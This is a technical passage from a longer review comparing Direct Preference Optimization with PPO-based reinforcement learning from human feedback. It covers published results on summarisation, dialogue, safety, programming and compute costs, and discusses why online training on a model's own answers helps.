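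*Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers.* Swamy and colleagues confirmed this, but found that reward models are already better on familiar data. An ordinary reward model predicted held-out comparisons best, followed by a policy-based reward without a reference model, and then by DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when the researchers used the three to pick the best of many new summaries. They think this difference still needs explaining, since all three started from the same network and data.

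### Is judging easier than generating?

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing a good one. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to pick the right turn at every junction. If the true reward is simple, a network may learn it from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, DPO would find the same policy as RLHF if its search were restricted in the same way. The only known way to impose that restriction is to train a reward model first.

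This is consistent with their result that the two methods have the same solutions. Computing a policy's implicit reward takes only a logarithm, while finding the best policy for a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. The policy can therefore be much harder to learn than the reward, even when both contain the same information. Shi and colleagues could prove this in their two-token example because the reward there depends on few features and the best policy on many.

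Judging summaries seems fairly simple. When Swamy and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one the same size, and a much larger one brought no clear improvement.

They also predicted that the advantage of online training would disappear on tasks where judging is no easier than writing. In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, so they had little to plan. Online training raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point. In another, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular human-written one. Calculating this requires the human summary, and a writer who had it could copy it. Online training did not improve the score, although another pass of offline DPO did slightly.

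Both results came out as predicted, but other explanations lead to the same predictions. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the comparisons cover them much better, and the coverage argument also implies a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, a reward model has no access to the human summary of a post outside its training data, so its scores would be poor, and training on poor scores should not help under any of the explanations.

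The experiment with less varied data also fits their view poorly. Summarising was no easier in that experiment than in the others, so a simpler reward should still have given online training from the fine-tuned model an advantage. Swamy and colleagues call the tie unsurprising, because the reward model was only relabelling the same kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already judged. Their explanation is reasonable, but it suggests that where the answers come from matters, as well as how hard they are to judge.

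Razin and colleagues object more directly that the difficulty of generating answers does not by itself explain why implicit rewards are less accurate, because their experiment with routes through a network showed that a policy can learn to judge answers it cannot write. Their own explanation, based on how policies learn about particular tokens, fits Swamy and colleagues' finding that policy-based rewards do worse even on familiar data. But this evidence concerns how well DPO judges answers. A simple reward model could still guide a policy to answers that DPO would not have found from the same comparisons.

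Increasing the amount of data would be a clearer test. If Swamy and colleagues are right, the advantage of online training should vanish once there are enough comparisons to determine the best policy directly. The advantage stayed roughly constant in their experiments, but they think summarisation would need far more comparisons than the dataset contains.

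## Measured comparisons of DPO and reinforcement learning

DPO outperformed PPO in the first published measurements, but PPO did better in most of the 2024 replies, by a small margin on chat and a large one on programming. Part of PPO's lead comes from differences other than the algorithm, such as whether the model trained on its own new answers.

### The DPO paper's experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested how well DPO maximises the RLHF objective on a task where they could measure the true reward. GPT-2-large, fine-tuned on film reviews, had to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward. In 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and other methods, they varied how strongly each run kept the policy close to the reference model, and they measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO had the highest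 reward at every level of divergence, even compared with PPO runs that received the classifier's score directly.

That last result points to a problem with the PPO runs. The optimum for PPO with the true reward is the best possible policy at its level of divergence, so if PPO ended below DPO, it had not reached that optimum. The experiment is therefore good evidence that DPO was easier to optimise, at least on a small model with noise-free labels.

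"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO and PPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. At a sampling temperature of 0, where a model always writes its most probable token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. At higher temperatures, where the choice of tokens is more random, PPO's summaries got much worse, while DPO's worsened less.

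People also compared three sets of summaries with PPO's at temperature 0, and GPT-4 made the same comparisons with two different prompts. The table shows how often each set won.

| Summaries | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, prompt that also asks for conciseness | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Supervised model, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

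With 272 responses, the 58% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so people probably did prefer DPO. GPT-4's choice depended on the prompt, and it chose PPO more often with the simple one. Rafailov and colleagues used the other prompt for their main results because, with the simple prompt, GPT-4 preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. In the second row, people chose the supervised model's summary over the PPO model's 43% of the time, which raises doubt about the PPO model. In Lee and colleagues' study, which used different models, people chose the supervised model's summary over the RLHF model's 27% of the time.

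The same DPO and PPO policies then summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. At temperature 0, DPO's win rate against the reference summaries was 0.36 and PPO's was 0.26. At temperature 0.25, the rates were 0.31 and 0.23. DPO therefore performed at least as well as PPO on the new subject, but a weak PPO model would also have produced this gap.

The dialogue experiment had no working PPO model to compare with DPO. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly released one but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base model, Pythia-2.8B. Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open. Rafailov and colleagues instead used best-of-128 sampling, in which a fine-tuned Pythia wrote 128 answers to each prompt and a reward model picked the best. DPO did about as well or better, using a small fraction of the compute per answer.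 But best-of-128 is only a rough substitute for PPO, because it can move a policy at most about 3.9 nats in KL divergence from its starting point. PPO can move it further, which may make the answers better or worse.

### Tuned PPO, safety and code

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether PPO had done badly in academic tests because of poor settings. Starting from a standard version of PPO, they rescaled the advantages in each batch, used larger batches, and slowly updated the reference policy toward the policy being trained. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one after another. The dialogue score is for Llama-2-7B and comes from a reward model that they did not use in training. The other columns give the share of APPS programming problems that Code Llama 34B solved within five attempts.

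| Training | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Standard PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| With rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches too | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference too | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

Standard PPO more than halved the success rate on introductory problems, so almost any method would have compared well with it. PPO's settings made little difference in dialogue. DPO scored 0.611, well below even standard PPO, and GPT-4 preferred tuned PPO's answers to DPO's by 42% to 30%, with 28% ties. However, the moving reference makes the comparison slightly uneven, because PPO's KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to its starting point.

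A safety experiment in "Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" shows how much DPO's result can depend on the data. The starting model, a Llama-2-7B, gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. It was trained on SafeRLHF, which labels answers for both helpfulness and safety. PPO raised the safety rate to 99.5%, and DPO raised it only to 55.4%. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers before DPO brought the rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe answers raised it to 80.8%. Also removing pairs with two safe answers raised it to 95.8% but made the model much less helpful.

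Iterative DPO reached 99.9% after four rounds of training on the model's own answers, labeled by a reward model. PPO's answers were still much more helpful, scoring 1.69 above a published reference model, while iterative DPO's scored 2.96 below it. All these figures come from the dataset's own evaluation models, so they do not measure how people would have judged the answers.

For programming tasks, Xu and colleagues could run each answer against test cases. In PPO, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. For iterative DPO, they sampled five programs per problem and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. If none of the five was correct, they took a correct solution from the dataset.

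| Model and test | Supervised | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B, APPS introductory | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| Code Llama 13B, APPS introductory | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| Code Llama 34B, APPS introductory | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Code Llama 34B, CodeContests | 15.2% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO had no advantage over supervised training at 7 billion parameters, but its advantage grew with model size. On CodeContests, a harder dataset, a model trained with ordinary DPO on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs solved no problems and wrote many meaningless snippets.

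These labels were almost free of errors, so noisy preferences cannot explain DPO's failure. But PPO was trained on a true reward rather than a learned reward model, so the result does not compare DPO with two-stage RLHF. DPO's score of zero also looks more like a collapsed run than a fair measure of what the method can do. A supervised term like the one Pang and colleagues used for mathematics might have prevented the collapse.

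### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

The comparison with the broadest set of tests is *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, by Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024). They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, and changed one part of the training at a time. They searched over settings for both algorithms and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks in six categories.

The choice of preference data mattered most. Training with DPO on each of 14 datasets separately gave average scores from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. The comparison of DPO with PPO then used the same pairs for both methods, drawn from five of these datasets, with at most 60,908 pairs from each.

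| Dataset | DPO, average | PPO, average | DPO, coding | PPO, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Ivison and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but it is based on five pairs of runs. They also give two scores, 62.2 and 61.7, for what they describe as the same PPO set-up on UltraFeedback. This half-point difference is not much smaller than the average gap between PPO and DPO.

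The differences between categories are larger, but several depend on a single dataset. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where the score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. The two methods scored within a point of each other on each of the other four datasets. Nectar accounts for most of PPO's 1.3-point lead on reasoning and much of DPO's 2.5-point lead on truthfulness. PPO's 2.9-point lead on coding is more consistent. More than half of it comes from DPO lowering the original model's score of 45.1, which PPO did not do.

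Better reward models improved the PPO policy little or not at all. A 70-billion-parameter reward model was much better than a 13-billion-parameter one at picking the best of 16 answers, but using it raised the policy's average score only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that gain came from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Training the smaller reward model on a wider mix of data raised its benchmark score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it was slightly worse.

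PPO can also use prompts that nobody has labelled, whereas ordinary DPO needs comparisons for each prompt. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on prompts from GSM8K's training set with a large reward model, accuracy rose from 46% before preference training to 62%. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mix did not improve the average score.

They repeated the main comparison on Llama 3 8B. The average rose from 61.3 to 64.1 with DPO, 64.9 with PPO and 65.8 with PPO and the larger reward model. (One sentence in the paper has DPO ahead here, which contradicts these scores.)

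### When new samples help

PPO differs from ordinary DPO both in its update and in the answers it learns from. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied these two differences separately in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They used artificial tasks in which the reward depended only on an answer's length, so they knew which policy was best.

In one task, the best answer was as short as possible, and the reference policy rarely wrote short answers. Sampling from the current policy more often, in smaller batches, made PPO learn faster and end with a better policy. In a second task, the best length was the average in the data, and sampling more often made almost no difference. Sampling more often helped most in a third task, which also rewarded short answers. Nearly all the answers in that task's comparisons were short, unlike those of the reference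 policy.

Tajwar and colleagues also ran DPO on pairs of new answers from the current policy, labelled by a reward model. This online version beat offline DPO and PPO in both tasks that rewarded short answers, but all the methods did about equally well when the reward favoured answers of average length. New samples therefore seem to matter most when training has to move the policy a long way. Length is a very simple reward, though, and they warn that online DPO will not always beat PPO. In their tests on ordinary preference data, frequent sampling also helped two other algorithms. Those tests used a model with 1.4 billion parameters and a reward model as the judge.

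### How much of the gap comes from the algorithm

In Xu and colleagues' dialogue tests, DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, so training on new answers labelled by a reward model closed roughly 60% of the gap. PPO's lead in GPT-4's direct comparisons narrowed too, from 42% against 30% for DPO to 36% against 28% for iterative DPO. Swamy and colleagues also found a clear gain from new answers in controlled experiments that used the DPO loss throughout. Most of PPO's lead in chat therefore probably comes from its data and reward model. In programming, iterative DPO remained far behind PPO, so new answers alone were not enough.

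Raheja and Pochhi attribute PPO's better results to a lack of diversity in the preference data, since DPO needs broader coverage of possible answers. Ivison and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. UltraFeedback contains answers from 17 models to prompts from several sources, yet PPO's lead was as large on it as on any other dataset.

The judging method can affect results as much as the choice of algorithm. In the DPO paper, changing the prompt for GPT-4, the judge, moved DPO's win rate by 7 points, more than the 4-point gap between DPO and PPO in the main summarization test. Length was also a problem in SLiC-HF's comparison with PPO, where the winning summaries were longer.

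Ivison and colleagues found a related problem with AlpacaEval 2, which uses a GPT-4 model as the judge, when GPT-4 had also labelled their training data. Weakening the KL penalty raised the AlpacaEval score but made mathematics worse. When they extended PPO to three passes through the prompts, the AlpacaEval score kept rising, but GSM8K accuracy peaked after one pass and the score for following precise instructions peaked after half a pass. A chat win rate can therefore measure agreement with the model that supplied the labels, which favours methods that optimise harder.

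### Time and memory

Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with both methods. PPO took three days on 256 TPU chips, plus about ten hours to train the reward model. DPO took nine hours on either 128 or 256 chips; they don't specify which. Including reward-model training, PPO therefore used roughly 9 to 18 times as much computing as DPO.

Generating answers took up more than 95% of PPO's training time. Generating them in batches eight times as large cut one run from 60 hours to 12, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0. The faster run still took longer than DPO when the time spent on the reward model is included.

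The memory gap depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. At the rates given earlier, 13-billion-parameter networks need 468 gigabytes for PPO and 234 for DPO, before working memory. Liu and colleagues note in their survey of DPO that newer algorithms such as GRPO don't use a critic. Removing the critic would reduce PPO's 468 gigabytes to 260, only 11% more than DPO needs. These newer algorithms still have to generate new answers, so they save much more memory than time.

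### Results on newer models

Apart from Llama 3 8B, the models in these comparisons date from 2023 or earlier. The more recent controlled experiments by Shi and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues also used older models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Their results help explain the gap but do not show how large it would be on a current model.

The 2025 scores for Olmo 3 and 3.1 come from a much stronger model and show the same split between chat and tasks with checkable answers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning after DPO improved mathematics further but removed DPO's gain in chat. Because reinforcement learning started from the DPO model and used different data and rewards, these scores measure what it adds to DPO and cannot show which method would have done better from the same starting point.

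### What the measurements support for each task

For summaries, the measurements suggest that DPO does as well as PPO when both rely on stored comparisons. DPO's lead in the original paper was small, and the PPO model may have been weak. Online DPO did better than both in tests by Guo and colleagues, which used a strong AI model as the judge during training.

PPO does slightly but fairly consistently better than DPO in chat and general assistance. Improving the preference data brings a larger gain than changing the algorithm, and DPO leaves more of the budget for that because it uses a tenth of PPO's computing or less. A developer with the resources to generate new answers could also train on them with the DPO loss, which closes much of the gap with PPO.

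The evidence on safety is mixed. PPO was far better than DPO on the unmodified SafeRLHF data. Iterative DPO matched PPO's safety but not its helpfulness. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, the two methods' safety scores differed by more than a point only after training on Chatbot Arena data, which made both models much less safe.

The strongest evidence for reinforcement learning over DPO comes from programming, where tests can check the answer, but it holds only for the larger models. The evidence from mathematics also favors reinforcement learning but is less direct, because it comes from adding larger reward models, extra prompts or a later training stage. For either task, the published failures of plain DPO are a reason to check its answers on real problems early in training.
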